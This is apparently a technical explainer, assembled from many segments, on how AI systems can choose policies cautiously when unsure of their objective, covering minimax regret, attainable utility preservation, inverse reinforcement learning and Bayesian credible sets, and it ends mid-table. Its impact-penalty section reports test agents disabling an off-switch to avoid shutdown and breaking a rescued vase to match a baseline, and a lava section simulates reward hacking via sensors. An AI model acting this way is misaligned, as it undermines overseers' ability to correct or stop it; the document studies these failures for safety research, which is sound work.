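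The second theorem is about minimax regret over mazes. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its average score in deployment is within ε of the best possible, for any mix of the same mazes. The proof relies on the policy being able to see which maze it is in. A single policy can then be optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible largest regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each maze.

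An AI that is unsure of its objective is in a worse position, because it can't learn which objective is right by observing its environment. Usually every policy has some regret under at least one candidate objective. In the four-objective example, the smallest possible maximum regret is 3.5, so no equivalent of the theorem can guarantee near-perfect behaviour there.

In the maze with cheese in the corner, ordinary training taught the mouse to go to the wrong place unless about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing. The regret-based methods add a second program that looks for mazes where the policy has high regret, so that the policy trains on them more often. All of these methods worked when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. In a second task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, ordinary training needed about 1% of the mazes to be distinguishing.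 At 0.1%, the mouse gradually stopped going to the wrong place if ordinary training ran for longer than the usual 200 million steps. At smaller shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training didn't match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million.

The strongest regret-based method held up in all three tasks at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to 0.001%. It used the exact best score for each maze, supplied by an algorithm that solved the maze, and designers would rarely have that information. In the third task, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, a version that had to estimate the best score from the policy's own attempts did worse than ordinary training. The policy seldom reached a high score in the distinguishing mazes, so the method underestimated its regret there.

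An appendix reports the same training on two of the tasks with maximin in place of minimax regret. The second program now searched for mazes with low scores instead of high regret, and it found mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese. In the corner task, for most of the training mixes, about 80% of the mazes it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary mazes from the generator. The mouse got no reward in the unsolvable mazes and learned nothing, and it ended up performing badly even in ordinary mazes. An unsolvable maze has no regret, because every policy scores 0 in it, so a search for high regret does not favor storing it.

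The equivalent among objectives is a candidate that scores every policy equally low. It sets the minimum under maximin, but every policy has zero regret under it. The parallel is also limited because Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the rare mazes where the two goals require different actions. A designer with several candidate objectives doesn't know which reward would be correct there.

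### Comparing a new policy with the one in use

A company or hospital that already has a working policy may only want to know whether a new one is better. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, treat the policy in use as the baseline. Their uncertainty is about dynamics, meaning how the world responds to actions. They build a set of models that probably contains the true one, and choose the policy π with the highest value of

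min over models m of [ value of π under m − value of the baseline under m ].

The same model scores both policies. Replacing the models with candidate objectives turns the formula into the guaranteed gain.

A more common test compares the new policy's value under the worst model with the old policy's value under the best one. Petrik and colleagues give an example of how this goes wrong. The new policy is optimal and earns 1 more than the old policy at the first step. Both policies then face the same uncertain event, worth either +10 or −10.

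| | Event worth +10 | Event worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Old policy | 10 | −10 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The new policy is better by 1 in both cases, but the common test rejects it because it compares the new policy's worst case, −9, with the old policy's best case, +10. The old policy would fail the same test against itself, since −10 is less than +10. Taking the difference between the policies in each case, and then the minimum of those differences, removes the uncertainty that affects both policies equally.

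Petrik and colleagues give a second example in which, as with the park and the workshop, only a lottery guarantees an average gain over the old policy. They also prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard when the dynamics are uncertain, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. As a practical substitute, they assume that the model is accurate for the old policy's actions, since most of the data comes from running that policy. The AI then departs from the old policy only where the model is good enough to support a change. In a simulated customer-service problem, averaged over 40 runs, this method did much better than the alternatives when data were scarce. Planning as if the model were exact sometimes did much worse than the old policy. When the dynamics are known and the list of objectives is finite, the problem is again a linear program, which is much easier to solve.

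### Penalising changes in what the AI could achieve

*Attainable utility preservation* uses a large set of objectives to make an AI cautious without requiring it to do well under any of them except one. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give an AI a main reward R, which may be wrong, and a set of auxiliary rewards R1 to Rn. Let Qi(s, a) be the most that the AI could still collect under Ri after taking action a in state s. The penalty for an action is

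PENALTY(s, a) = sum over i of | Qi(s, a) − Qi(s, do nothing) |,

and the AI maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

SCALE is usually the sum of the Qi for doing nothing, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Breaking an expensive machine, for example, changes how well the AI could pursue every goal that involves the machine, so it carries a large penalty even if R has no term for machines.

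The penalty adds up changes across the auxiliary rewards, so no single one can rule out an action, whereas u4 can under maximin. Adding more auxiliary rewards doesn't necessarily make the AI more cautious, because SCALE grows along with the penalty. Its caution depends mainly on λ. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, so the AI could collect no further auxiliary reward. The penalty then equalled SCALE, and the adjusted reward for reaching the goal was 1 − λ. This was 0.33 at their usual λ of 0.67, and when λ was above 1, the AI never reached the goal.

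The auxiliary rewards in these tests were random and didn't have to include the right objective, yet as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues suggest this is because the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. An AI that pushes a crate into a corner and can't get it back out loses access to many states of the world, so it becomes worse at many goals at once. They ran these tests in very small grid worlds, and it is uncertain how well random rewards would work in a complicated setting.

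*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticises the original method for giving designers no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety and no formal guarantee about how often violations occur. Its own method adjusts λ during operation to keep the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes within a limit. It also uses other scoring functions in place of Q-values, which the AI would have to compute for every auxiliary reward.

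### Which baseline

The penalty depends on what the AI compares its action with, and Turner and colleagues tried three possibilities.

| Baseline | The AI compares its effects with | What went wrong in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world when the AI began | It blocked a pallet that was already on its way to a person, and it disabled its off-switch |
| Inaction | the world as it would be if the AI had never acted | It rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, then put the vase back to break |
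| Stepwise inaction | doing nothing at the current step | Nothing, when the AI planned several steps ahead |

With a starting-state baseline, every change counts as damage, including changes other people make. With an inaction baseline, an AI that saves a vase from breaking has a reason to break it afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the AI had done nothing. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids both problems, because each effect counts only once and the AI does not have to return the world to an earlier course.

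The stepwise version can still miss delayed effects. For example, an auxiliary reward might give the AI 1 for every step it remains switched on, with rewards worth 0.4% less for each step of delay. Under that reward, disabling the off-switch now is worth 250 and waiting one step to disable it is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. The penalty becomes large if the calculation looks several steps ahead and assumes the AI does nothing after its first action, because disabling the switch is then compared with being off. The AI accepted shutdown only when the penalty counted increases as well as decreases in what it could achieve, because avoiding shutdown lets it achieve more.

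Inaction is a poor baseline where doing nothing is dangerous. An AI driving a car cannot safely stop steering, so a sensible baseline would be a default policy such as slowing down and pulling over. The baseline also determines what counts as harm. Suppose an AI dispatches ambulances, and the existing practice is to send the nearest one. Sending an ambulance from the other side of the city is almost always better than sending nobody, but it is worse than the existing practice. A default policy that works well is therefore a stricter test than inaction, but if the policy neglects some patients, an AI that neglects them equally will seem acceptable.

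### An option nobody takes can change the choice

Minimax regret has a well-known weakness, *menu dependence*, which means that adding an option can change the choice between the old ones. If only Careful and Nothing are available, the best scores under u1, u2, u3 and u4 are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The largest regret is then 1 for Careful and 3 for Nothing, so the rule picks Careful. Adding an option called Drastic, which scores −10 under u1, u2 and u3 and 5 under u4, raises the best score under u4 from 0 to 5.

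| Policy | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Drastic | 13 | 12 | 11 | 0 | 13 |

Adding Drastic makes the AI switch from Careful to Nothing, even though it rejects Drastic itself. Maximin and comparison with a fixed baseline don't have this problem, because Careful's score under either rule is the same whether or not Drastic is available.

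Allowing lotteries doesn't solve this problem. When only Careful and Nothing are available, the best lottery gives Careful a probability of 3/4 and Nothing 1/4. When Drastic is added, the best lottery gives Careful 13/19 and Drastic 6/19, and never picks Nothing. That lottery does worse than doing nothing under u1, u2 and u3, which together have 97% of the posterior weight. If Drastic scored 100 under u4 instead of 5, the best lottery would pick Drastic about 89% of the time and Careful otherwise.

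This matters more for an AI than for a planner with two treatments, because an AI's menu is everything it could do. A more capable system has more extreme options, and just one that scores very well under a doubtful objective can change how the system chooses among ordinary options.

A defender of minimax regret can answer that Drastic is relevant even though the AI doesn't take it. If u4 is right, Drastic would have gained 5 points, which the AI misses because it doesn't know the objective. Manski describes regret as a measure of that loss. He also favours judging decision rules by the consequences of the choices they recommend, instead of starting from axioms that seem appealing. On that approach, a designer shouldn't reject minimax regret merely because it breaks an axiom that forbids menu dependence.

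The reply explains why the regrets under u4 went up, but both went up by 5. Careful still beats Nothing by 3 under u1 and loses to it by 1 under u4, as before. The switch makes sense only if losing one more point under u4 matters more when the AI is already 5 points short. Someone who thinks large shortfalls are disproportionately bad can accept that, but someone who cares about what happens to people under each objective, and not about what might have happened, has no reason to.

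A designer can reduce this problem by measuring regret only against a fixed list of policies that people would be willing to use. If the list contains Careful and Nothing but not Drastic, the AI again picks Careful when it has to choose a single policy. The rule becomes comparison with a baseline if the list contains only the baseline, and ordinary minimax regret if it contains every available policy.

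## Sets of rewards consistent with observed behaviour

A designer who can't write down the right objective can sometimes watch a person who already does the task well. *Inverse reinforcement learning* finds reward functions that explain what that person, the *demonstrator*, does, and there are usually many. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal or nearly so, and the designer can use it as the candidate set for a worst-case rule.

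### When behaviour is optimal

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the basic condition in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Let π(s) be the action the demonstrator takes in state s, and V(s) the total reward the demonstrator earns from s onwards under a reward function r. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The demonstrator's policy is optimal under r if and only if, for every state s and action a,

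r(s, π(s)) + γ × [average V of the next state after π(s)] ≥ r(s, a) + γ × [average V of the next state after a].

The left side is the value of following the policy, and the right side is the value of departing from it once and then returning. If no single departure increases the value, no series of departures does either.

A reward function that gives 0 for everything makes both sides 0, so it satisfies the condition for any behaviour. If r satisfies the condition, so does r multiplied by 3 or 3,000, because this multiplies both sides by the same number.

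*Potential shaping* also leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run through states s0, s1, s2 and so on, the additions come to

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + … = −Φ(s0),

because every term except the first cancels. The total depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's score by the same amount and only moves the objective's zero point.

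### What more data can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows how much each kind of data reveals about the reward function when the data are unlimited. A reward function is *partially identifiable* if several candidates still fit the data. This ambiguity is harmless if all the candidates lead to the same choice in the task at hand.

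Which rewards are consistent with observed behaviour depends on what the designer assumes about the demonstrator. One theorem assumes that the demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time. If such a demonstrator never turns right, turning right must be worse than turning left. This rules out the all-zero reward, under which both turns are optimal, but it doesn't rule out rescaled or shaped versions of the true reward.

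Another theorem covers a demonstrator who makes mistakes in a known pattern, and makes a mistake less often the more reward it loses. Suppose a person chooses once between two paths, and the odds of taking the left one are e^d to 1, where d is its advantage in reward. If the probability of going left is 88%, d is about 2. We can therefore infer the scale of the reward, which we couldn't do from perfect behaviour. But this works only if the assumed pattern of mistakes is right, and Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations rarely fit such models exactly.

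Demonstrations provide little information about rewards in places the demonstrator never goes. They can also leave rewards undetermined in ways that matter only in a new environment. If an action leads to place A or place B with equal chances, rewards of +10 for A and −10 for B explain the same behaviour as 0 for both. If the action always leads to B in the new environment, its reward is −10 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on the next state in this way, many kinds of data don't limit the average reward of any action whose effects have changed.

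### Estimating the set

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) described the whole feasible set with a formula, which Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, restate. If the demonstrator visits every state, each reward function in the set has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × [average V of the next state after a] − c(s, a).

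V can be any list of numbers, one per state. The term c(s, a) is 0 for actions the demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. Setting V and c to 0 everywhere gives the all-zero reward.

In practice, the designer has to estimate both the policy and the effects of actions from data. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the designer overestimates by 5 percentage points the chance that an action leads to a state worth 10 instead of one worth 0. For the same V and c, the reward for that action is off by 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. If the sample misses an action that the demonstrator occasionally takes, the designer will allow c to be above 0 for that action, and the estimated set will be too large. This is the safer error for a cautious AI, since the true reward is still in the set.

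### Allowing for mistakes

If the demonstrator is imperfect, the true reward may fail the exact condition and be excluded from the set. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) allows for this with a tolerance, ε.

They start by describing each state with k features, such as the type of terrain, each scored from 0 to 1. The reward for a state is a weighted sum of its features, with every weight between −1 and 1. A policy π has a list of feature totals μ(π), with later steps counting for less, and its value under weights w is w·μ(π). The weights w belong to the candidate set if

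w·μ(demonstrator) ≥ w·μ(π) − ε for every policy π.

Reward weights w are consistent with the demonstrations if the demonstrator's score under w falls at most ε short of the best possible score. To test a given w, an engineer finds the best policy under w and compares its score with the demonstrator's. If the gap is larger than ε, comparing the two gives an inequality that rules out w and perhaps many other weights. The AI then picks the policy with the highest worst-case score over the remaining weights. Huang and colleagues prove that a computer can solve this problem exactly in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size. They also give a faster approximation, whose error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

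Their example has two routes and two basic rewards, A and B. The demonstrator takes the top route.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Top route | 100 | 70 |
| Bottom route | 90 | 90 |

The demonstrator is optimal under A and falls 20 short of the best route under B. With a tolerance of ε = 25, the set therefore contains both rewards and all mixtures of them. Under a mixture that gives B a share q, the top route scores 100 − 30q and the bottom route scores 90, so the demonstrator falls 30q − 10 short when q is above 1/3. The set therefore includes every mixture with q up to (10 + ε)/30, capped at 1.

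| ε | Largest share of B | Top's lowest score | Bottom's lowest score | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 70 | 90 | Bottom |
| 10 | 2/3 | 80 | 90 | Bottom |
| 0 | 1/3 | 90 | 90 | Either |

If the designer considered only A and B, with no mixtures, a tolerance of 10 or 0 would leave only A, and maximin would pick the top route, whose worst score would be 100.

If the AI is instead scored relative to the demonstrator, the bottom route scores 10 less than the demonstrator under A at every tolerance, so the AI stays on the top route. Under minimax regret, an AI that must pick a single route chooses the bottom at ε = 25, is indifferent at ε = 10 and chooses the top at ε = 0. Huang and colleagues call the bottom route more robust, but that depends on where each reward's zero point is set, as it always does with maximin. Adding 30 to both routes' scores under B leaves the set at ε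 = 25 unchanged, but an AI using maximin would then switch to the top route.

The tolerance also depends on the scale of the rewards. With ε at 5, a reward function under which the demonstrator falls 50 short of the best score is not in the set, but the same function divided by 10 is. The set therefore includes a scaled-down version of every reward function, even the reverse of the true one. Huang and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this by requiring the demonstrator to achieve a fixed share of the best score, such as 90%, but it assumes that the best score is positive.

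The demonstrations don't determine the right tolerance ε. In Zhou and Li (2024), *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the tolerance starts small and the designer adjusts it based on how well the trained policy performs, which requires some independent way to judge success. Their method applies minimax regret to the resulting set. In simulated mazes where the agent could see only a small area ahead, Zhou and Li gave it ten demonstrations from one layout and tested it in different ones. It did better in the new layouts than three standard imitation methods, two of which fit a single reward function. The test changed both the set and the decision rule, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tolerance.

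### Terrain the demonstrator never crossed

Huang and colleagues tested their method on a problem much like Alice's lava. The demonstrator moved around a small grid with four types of terrain. The AI then had to cross a grid 25 times the size that also had a fifth type. The demonstrations put no limit on the fifth weight, so in the worst case it is −1, and the AI avoided that terrain completely. On the other four types, it largely followed the demonstrator's preferences. A comparison policy that used the true weights for the first four types and a random guess for the fifth crossed the new terrain. The AI would have made the same detour even if the fifth terrain had been a harmless shortcut.

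More demonstrations can remove such detours. Each demonstrator, or each environment in which one demonstrator works, gives its own feasible set. The true reward must lie in all of these sets, so the candidate set is their intersection. Huang and colleagues tested this with a simulated cart that balances a pole, on a track with a blue block on the left and a yellow block on the right. The first demonstrator had worked with only the blue block and kept to the right. An AI that learned from this demonstrator alone stayed in a narrow band and avoided both blocks. A second demonstrator, who had worked with only the yellow block, was willing to pass it. With both sets of demonstrations, the AI used a wider stretch of track on the right.

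A second source of data helps only if it rules out a reward function that the first allows. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data from one environment leave similar ambiguity about the reward, and suggest that data from several environments would reduce it more.

Taking the intersection also assumes that all the demonstrators share one objective. Suppose one person always makes a room as hot as possible and another always makes it as cold as possible. With no tolerance, the only rewards under which both are optimal are those that don't depend on temperature, so the intersection contains neither person's objective. If demonstrators differ because they want different things, the designer needs to take the union of their sets to keep a candidate for each of them.

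### Whether the AI can beat the demonstrator

Suppose the baseline is the demonstrator's own policy, and that policy is optimal under every candidate reward. It is then also optimal under every weighted average of the candidates, because a policy's value under an average reward is the average of its values under the individual rewards. By the earlier condition on weighted averages, no policy in that environment has a positive guaranteed gain, so the AI can only copy the demonstrator or choose a policy that does exactly as well under every candidate.

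A tolerance ε above zero doesn't by itself raise the AI's guaranteed gain over the demonstrator above 0. The AI can beat the demonstrator by up to ε under some candidate rewards, but the guaranteed gain stays at 0 if any candidate makes the demonstrator optimal, and the all-zero reward always does.

Moving to a new environment may not help either. One possible reward function gives 1 whenever the AI takes the action the demonstrator would take in that state, and 0 otherwise. It explains the demonstrations perfectly and makes the demonstrator's policy optimal however the environment changes. If a commuter always takes the long road to the station, and then a bridge opens that halves the journey, the set still contains a reward for taking the long road for its own sake. So an AI can be guaranteed to do better than the demonstrator only if the designer rules out such reward functions in advance.

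In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2008), Umar Syed and Robert Schapire assume that the designer knows whether more or less of each feature is better. Their candidate set contains every list of non-negative feature weights that add up to 1, including those that would not explain the demonstrator's behaviour. They use the demonstrator only as a baseline, and the AI maximises its guaranteed gain over that baseline.

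Suppose a courier scores 4 for punctuality and 6 for undamaged parcels, and another policy scores 5 and 8. The second policy is better by 1 on punctuality and 2 on parcels, so it is better by at least 1 under every weighting that Syed and Schapire allow. Inverse reinforcement learning with weights from −1 to 1 would leave open the possibility that the courier dislikes being punctual. With a weight of −1 on punctuality and 0 on parcels, the courier's policy is better by 1, so the AI can't count switching to the second policy as an improvement.

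Under inverse reinforcement learning, the courier's lateness may reflect a preference, while Syed and Schapire treat it as a mistake. Their approach is reasonable when the signs are obvious, as they are for undamaged parcels. But if the designer gets a sign wrong, the AI's guaranteed improvement may be a loss under the true objective.

If each feature is good on its own, neither route in the two-route example is guaranteed to improve on the demonstrator. Huang and colleagues point out that apprenticeship learning of this kind returns the top route, because the bottom route does worse than the demonstrator under A.

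### Why the rewards need bounds

Scaling a reward up leaves behaviour unchanged, so the exact feasible set contains arbitrarily large multiples of every reward in it. If a policy falls 2 short of the best score under one of these rewards, it falls 2,000 short under that reward multiplied by 1,000. A policy's worst-case regret over the set is therefore zero if the policy is optimal under all of them, and infinite otherwise.

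The demonstrator's policy passes that test in the demonstrator's own environment, but in a new environment there may be no policy that passes. Lazzati and Metelli construct a case in which every policy has infinite worst-case regret. In a simpler version, a person is in a room with three buttons, none of which lets the person leave, and always presses the first. In the AI's version of the room, the second button opens a door to a room that the person never saw. One candidate reward gives k for each step in the new room and 0 for everything else. Another gives k for each press of the first button and 0 for everything else. Both are consistent with what the person did, but no policy is optimal under both. The worst-case regret of every policy, including lotteries, grows with k, so if k has no upper limit, minimax regret can't be used to rank the policies.

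One remedy is to limit each weight to between −1 and 1, as Huang and colleagues do. Lazzati and Metelli put the same limits on the reward for every state and action when they describe worst-case methods, but note that it isn't clear what bias this introduces. The limits matter most for the weights that the demonstrations give the least information about. If the designer let the weight on the fifth terrain go down to −10 instead of −1, the AI would accept losing ten times as much reward on a detour to avoid it.

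Small rewards also cause a problem. If the set contains a reward function and all its shrunken versions, a policy's smallest gain across the set is at most 0, even if the policy does well under every non-zero candidate. Syed and Schapire avoid both problems by requiring the weights to add up to 1. Huang and colleagues also let the designer add known facts, such as a lower bound on what a certain policy earns, which can exclude the all-zero reward. Minimax regret needs only the upper limit, because every policy has zero regret under the all-zero reward.

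### Using the centre of the set

Lazzati and Metelli think worst-case methods may be too conservative, so they propose planning with the *centroid*, the average of all the reward functions in a bounded part of the feasible set. They prove that planning this way is the same as minimising average regret over that part. The approach resembles averaging over a posterior, but their weights are a mathematical device and don't represent beliefs about the demonstrator.

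The average depends on the shape of the bounds. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with two states and four possible fixed policies. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and later rewards count almost fully, one of the four policies is optimal for only a sixth of the reward functions by volume, where an equal share would be a quarter. They therefore place bounds on the values that states and actions have under optimal behaviour instead of on the rewards, and choose those bounds so that every fixed policy is optimal for an equal share of the reward functions.

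For an optimal demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state, the centroid is 1 for the demonstrated action in a state the demonstrator visited and 0 for any other action there. In the version that the AI estimates from data, every action in an unvisited state gets 1/A, where A is the number of actions.

Lazzati and Metelli simulated this on a 10-by-10 grid, with actions for moving in four directions or staying put. In the new grid the directions were reversed, so choosing "right" moved the AI left. The centroid still rewarded the AI for choosing "right" wherever the demonstrator had. The resulting policy closely resembled one designed to match how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. The simulations don't measure whether this behaviour serves the demonstrator's real goal. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge earlier evidence that a similar reward, for demonstrators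 who act partly at random, can produce errors in new environments.

The main objection to using a centroid is that it loses the worst-case guarantee. If the candidates' weights on lava are spread evenly between −1 and 1, their average is 0, and the AI will cross lava whenever convenient. With five actions, the estimated centroid assigns a reward of 0.2 to each step in any cell the demonstrator never visited, including one full of lava, but 0 to a harmless action the demonstrator never took in a cell it did visit.

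Earlier in the same year, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, had argued for keeping the guarantee. Their method chooses the output with the smallest worst-case error over the feasible set, and reports how large that error could be. They tested it on a simulated person who preferred one policy to another by 0.39. The AI received one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of single runs. Among the rewards that fitted all this feedback, the strength of the preference ranged from −0.62 to 1.02.

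The method returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. An AI that used an arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by 1.64. The actual error was only 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the feedback was not enough to determine which of the two policies the person preferred. A centroid would also have given a single number, but without an error bound to show this uncertainty.

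## Credible regions from a probability distribution over objectives

The feasible reward set treats a far-fetched explanation of someone's behaviour the same as a plausible one. A designer who assigns each explanation a probability can leave out the least likely ones. The candidate set is then a credible region, and the designer chooses how much of the posterior probability it must contain.

### From demonstrations to probabilities

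Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start with a prior over reward functions and treat each of the demonstrator's actions as evidence. They assume that the demonstrator usually chooses well but sometimes makes mistakes. Let Q(s, a, r) be the total reward under r for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The probability that the demonstrator takes action a is then

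P(a | s, r) = e^(α·Q(s, a, r)) / [ sum over actions b of e^(α·Q(s, b, r)) ].

Researchers call this model *Boltzmann rationality*. The number α is the designer's confidence in the demonstrator. At α = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and at very large α it makes almost no mistakes. The posterior probability of r is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the product of P(a | s, r) over all observed actions.

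Suppose a person chooses ten times between two options. Under reward A the first option is better by 1, and under reward B the second is better by 1. With α at 1, each choice of the first option multiplies the odds of A by e (about 2.7), and each choice of the second divides them by e. If the person picks the first option six times and the second four times, the odds of A rise from even to e², or about 7.4 to 1, a posterior probability of 88%.

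The prior matters most in states the demonstrator never visited. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between fixed bounds if the designer knows nothing about the rewards, and a prior concentrated near zero if most states probably have little reward. For a task with a few goals, they suggest a prior that favours very low and very high rewards.

There are too many reward functions to list, so the method samples them with a random walk that spends more time among the more probable ones. It then plans with the average of the samples. This provably minimises the expected loss, but like any averaging it adds no caution.

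### Turning the probabilities into a set

To build a credible region from a list of objectives, the designer adds them from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds the chosen level. In the example with Bold, Careful and Nothing, the objectives have weights of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%.

| Level | Objectives in the set | Their total probability | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | u1, u2 | 85% | Bold |
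| 95% | u1, u2, u3 | 97% | Careful |
| 99% | u1, u2, u3, u4 | 100% | Nothing |

Each step up gives more protection and costs some expected benefit.

The result depends on how finely the designer divides the objectives. Suppose the designer replaces u1 with 30 nearly identical versions, each with probability 2%. The designer's beliefs are essentially the same, but u4, at 3%, is now more probable than any single version of u1. It enters the set before all of them, so maximin picks Nothing even at the 80% level. The designer could avoid this by grouping objectives that score the available policies alike, but would have to decide how similar two objectives must be to be grouped.

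### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a reward function that a designer has written down. They call it a *proxy reward*, because it stands in for the true objective, and they treat it as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that

P(proxy | true reward, training environment) is proportional to e^(β × average true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces in training),

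where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

Suppose Alice can write a proxy that sends her robot around the grass or one that sends it across. If she dislikes grass, going around is worth 3 to her and going across is worth 1. If she doesn't mind grass, the values are 2 and 3. With β at 1, she writes the proxy for going around with probability 88% if she dislikes grass and 27% if she doesn't mind it. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, seeing her write that proxy raises the probability that she dislikes grass to 77%.

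The proxy is no evidence about lava, which her training maps don't contain, even if it gives lava an explicit weight of zero.

The posterior is hard to calculate because the probability of writing one proxy depends on how well every other proxy would have done, and evaluating each proxy requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One considers only a random sample of the other proxies. The other works out how the robot would behave in training under the written proxy, then applies inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times. With either shortcut, the robot plans for the worst case among objectives sampled from the posterior.

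### The lava experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps with a target to reach. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared the robot with one that simply maximised the proxy, and measured the share of runs in which each entered lava.

In the simplest test, the robots could identify every type of terrain directly, and the worst-case robot reliably avoided lava. A second test imitated reward hacking by giving the robots two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The worst-case robot entered this lava less often than the other robot did, because some of its sampled rewards relied on one sensor and some on the other.

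A harder version had no lava indicator. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and the designer's intended values were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted a reward directly to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains, the results were close to those of the simple test. When they first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse. The classifier often labelled at least one lava cell as a target, and the planner received only the label.

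In a preliminary comparison, the robot was much more reliable when it took the minimum separately at each step than when it took it over the whole path, even though the stepwise minimum corresponds to a larger and more cautious set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the limited sample. Suppose a path crosses two new terrains, and each sampled reward penalises each terrain with an independent probability of 1/4. With ten samples, the chance that at least one sample penalises both terrains is about 48%. The chance that each terrain is penalised by at least one sample, which is enough for the stepwise minimum to penalise both, is about 89%.

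Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting every feature by a constant in training leaves the posterior unchanged, so the robot can't use the posterior to decide where to put each sample's zero point. They tried three ways to set it.

| Score 0 goes to | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|
| The starting state | It tends to stay put when the samples disagree |
| The average features of its training behaviour | It tries to behave as it did in training |
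| A benchmark computed from all possible paths | It looks for a path that compares well with the others under every sample |

The second worked best, probably because a path like those in training was usually available on the test maps. The tests therefore give little information about what happens when every route crosses something new. The researchers also point out that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava.

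### How many samples are enough

If the posterior is right, the true objective is like one more draw from it. For a policy chosen before the samples are drawn, the true value and the values under k independent samples therefore come from the same distribution. Each of these k + 1 values is equally likely to be the lowest, so the true value is below all the sampled values with probability 1/(k + 1), which is 5% for 19 samples and 1% for 99.

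*Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) uses the general form of this result to check posteriors. If a posterior is right, the true value is equally likely to have any rank among draws from it.

Ties lower the probability, to about 2.2% for Bold with 19 samples from the four-objective posterior. But the AI's choice now depends on which samples it happens to draw, even when the evidence is the same. The 19 samples include u4 about 44% of the time, and maximin then picks Nothing. It picks Careful about half the time and Bold about 5% of the time. With 99 samples, it picks Nothing 95% of the time.

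The 1/(k + 1) rule fails if the AI uses the samples to choose its policy. Suppose a homeowner asks an AI to remove 500 of the 1,000 plants in a garden. The homeowner treasures one plant, and the AI considers each plant equally likely to be the one. If the AI chose the 500 before drawing 19 samples of which plant is treasured, the chance that its list included the treasured plant but none of the sampled plants would be below one in a million. But if the AI sees the samples first, it will spare the sampled plants, at most 19, and remove 500 others. Its worst sampled score then shows no loss, yet it has a 50% chance of removing the treasured plant.

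Drawing 19 fresh samples after choosing the policy restores the 5% figure, provided the AI doesn't keep revising the policy until one passes. The AI can also draw more samples at the start. If there are 1,000 possible policies, 225 samples are enough to be 99% sure that the chosen policy has at most a 5% chance of scoring below its lowest score on the samples, whichever policy the AI picks. The number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of policies.

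### Covering the objective and covering the value

A 95% credible region avoids the problem with the garden. If the true objective is in the region, every policy, including the one the AI chose, has a true value at least as high as its minimum value over the region. The drawback is that this guarantee also covers thousands of policies the AI will never use.

Petrik and Russell (2019) argue in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that a set of possible dynamics only needs to give a valid lower bound for the policy the AI ends up with, which usually takes a much smaller set than a confidence region. (This is Reazul Hasan Russell, not Stuart Russell.) The same reasoning applies to sets of objectives.

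Suppose an objective is a list of d feature weights with independent normal posteriors, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that a policy's value therefore also has a standard deviation of 1. To get a lower bound that holds with 95% probability, a designer should subtract 1.64 from the policy's average value. Taking the minimum over a spherical 95% credible region instead subtracts the sphere's radius.

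| Number of features | Subtracted by a 95% region | Needed for one policy |
|---|---|---|
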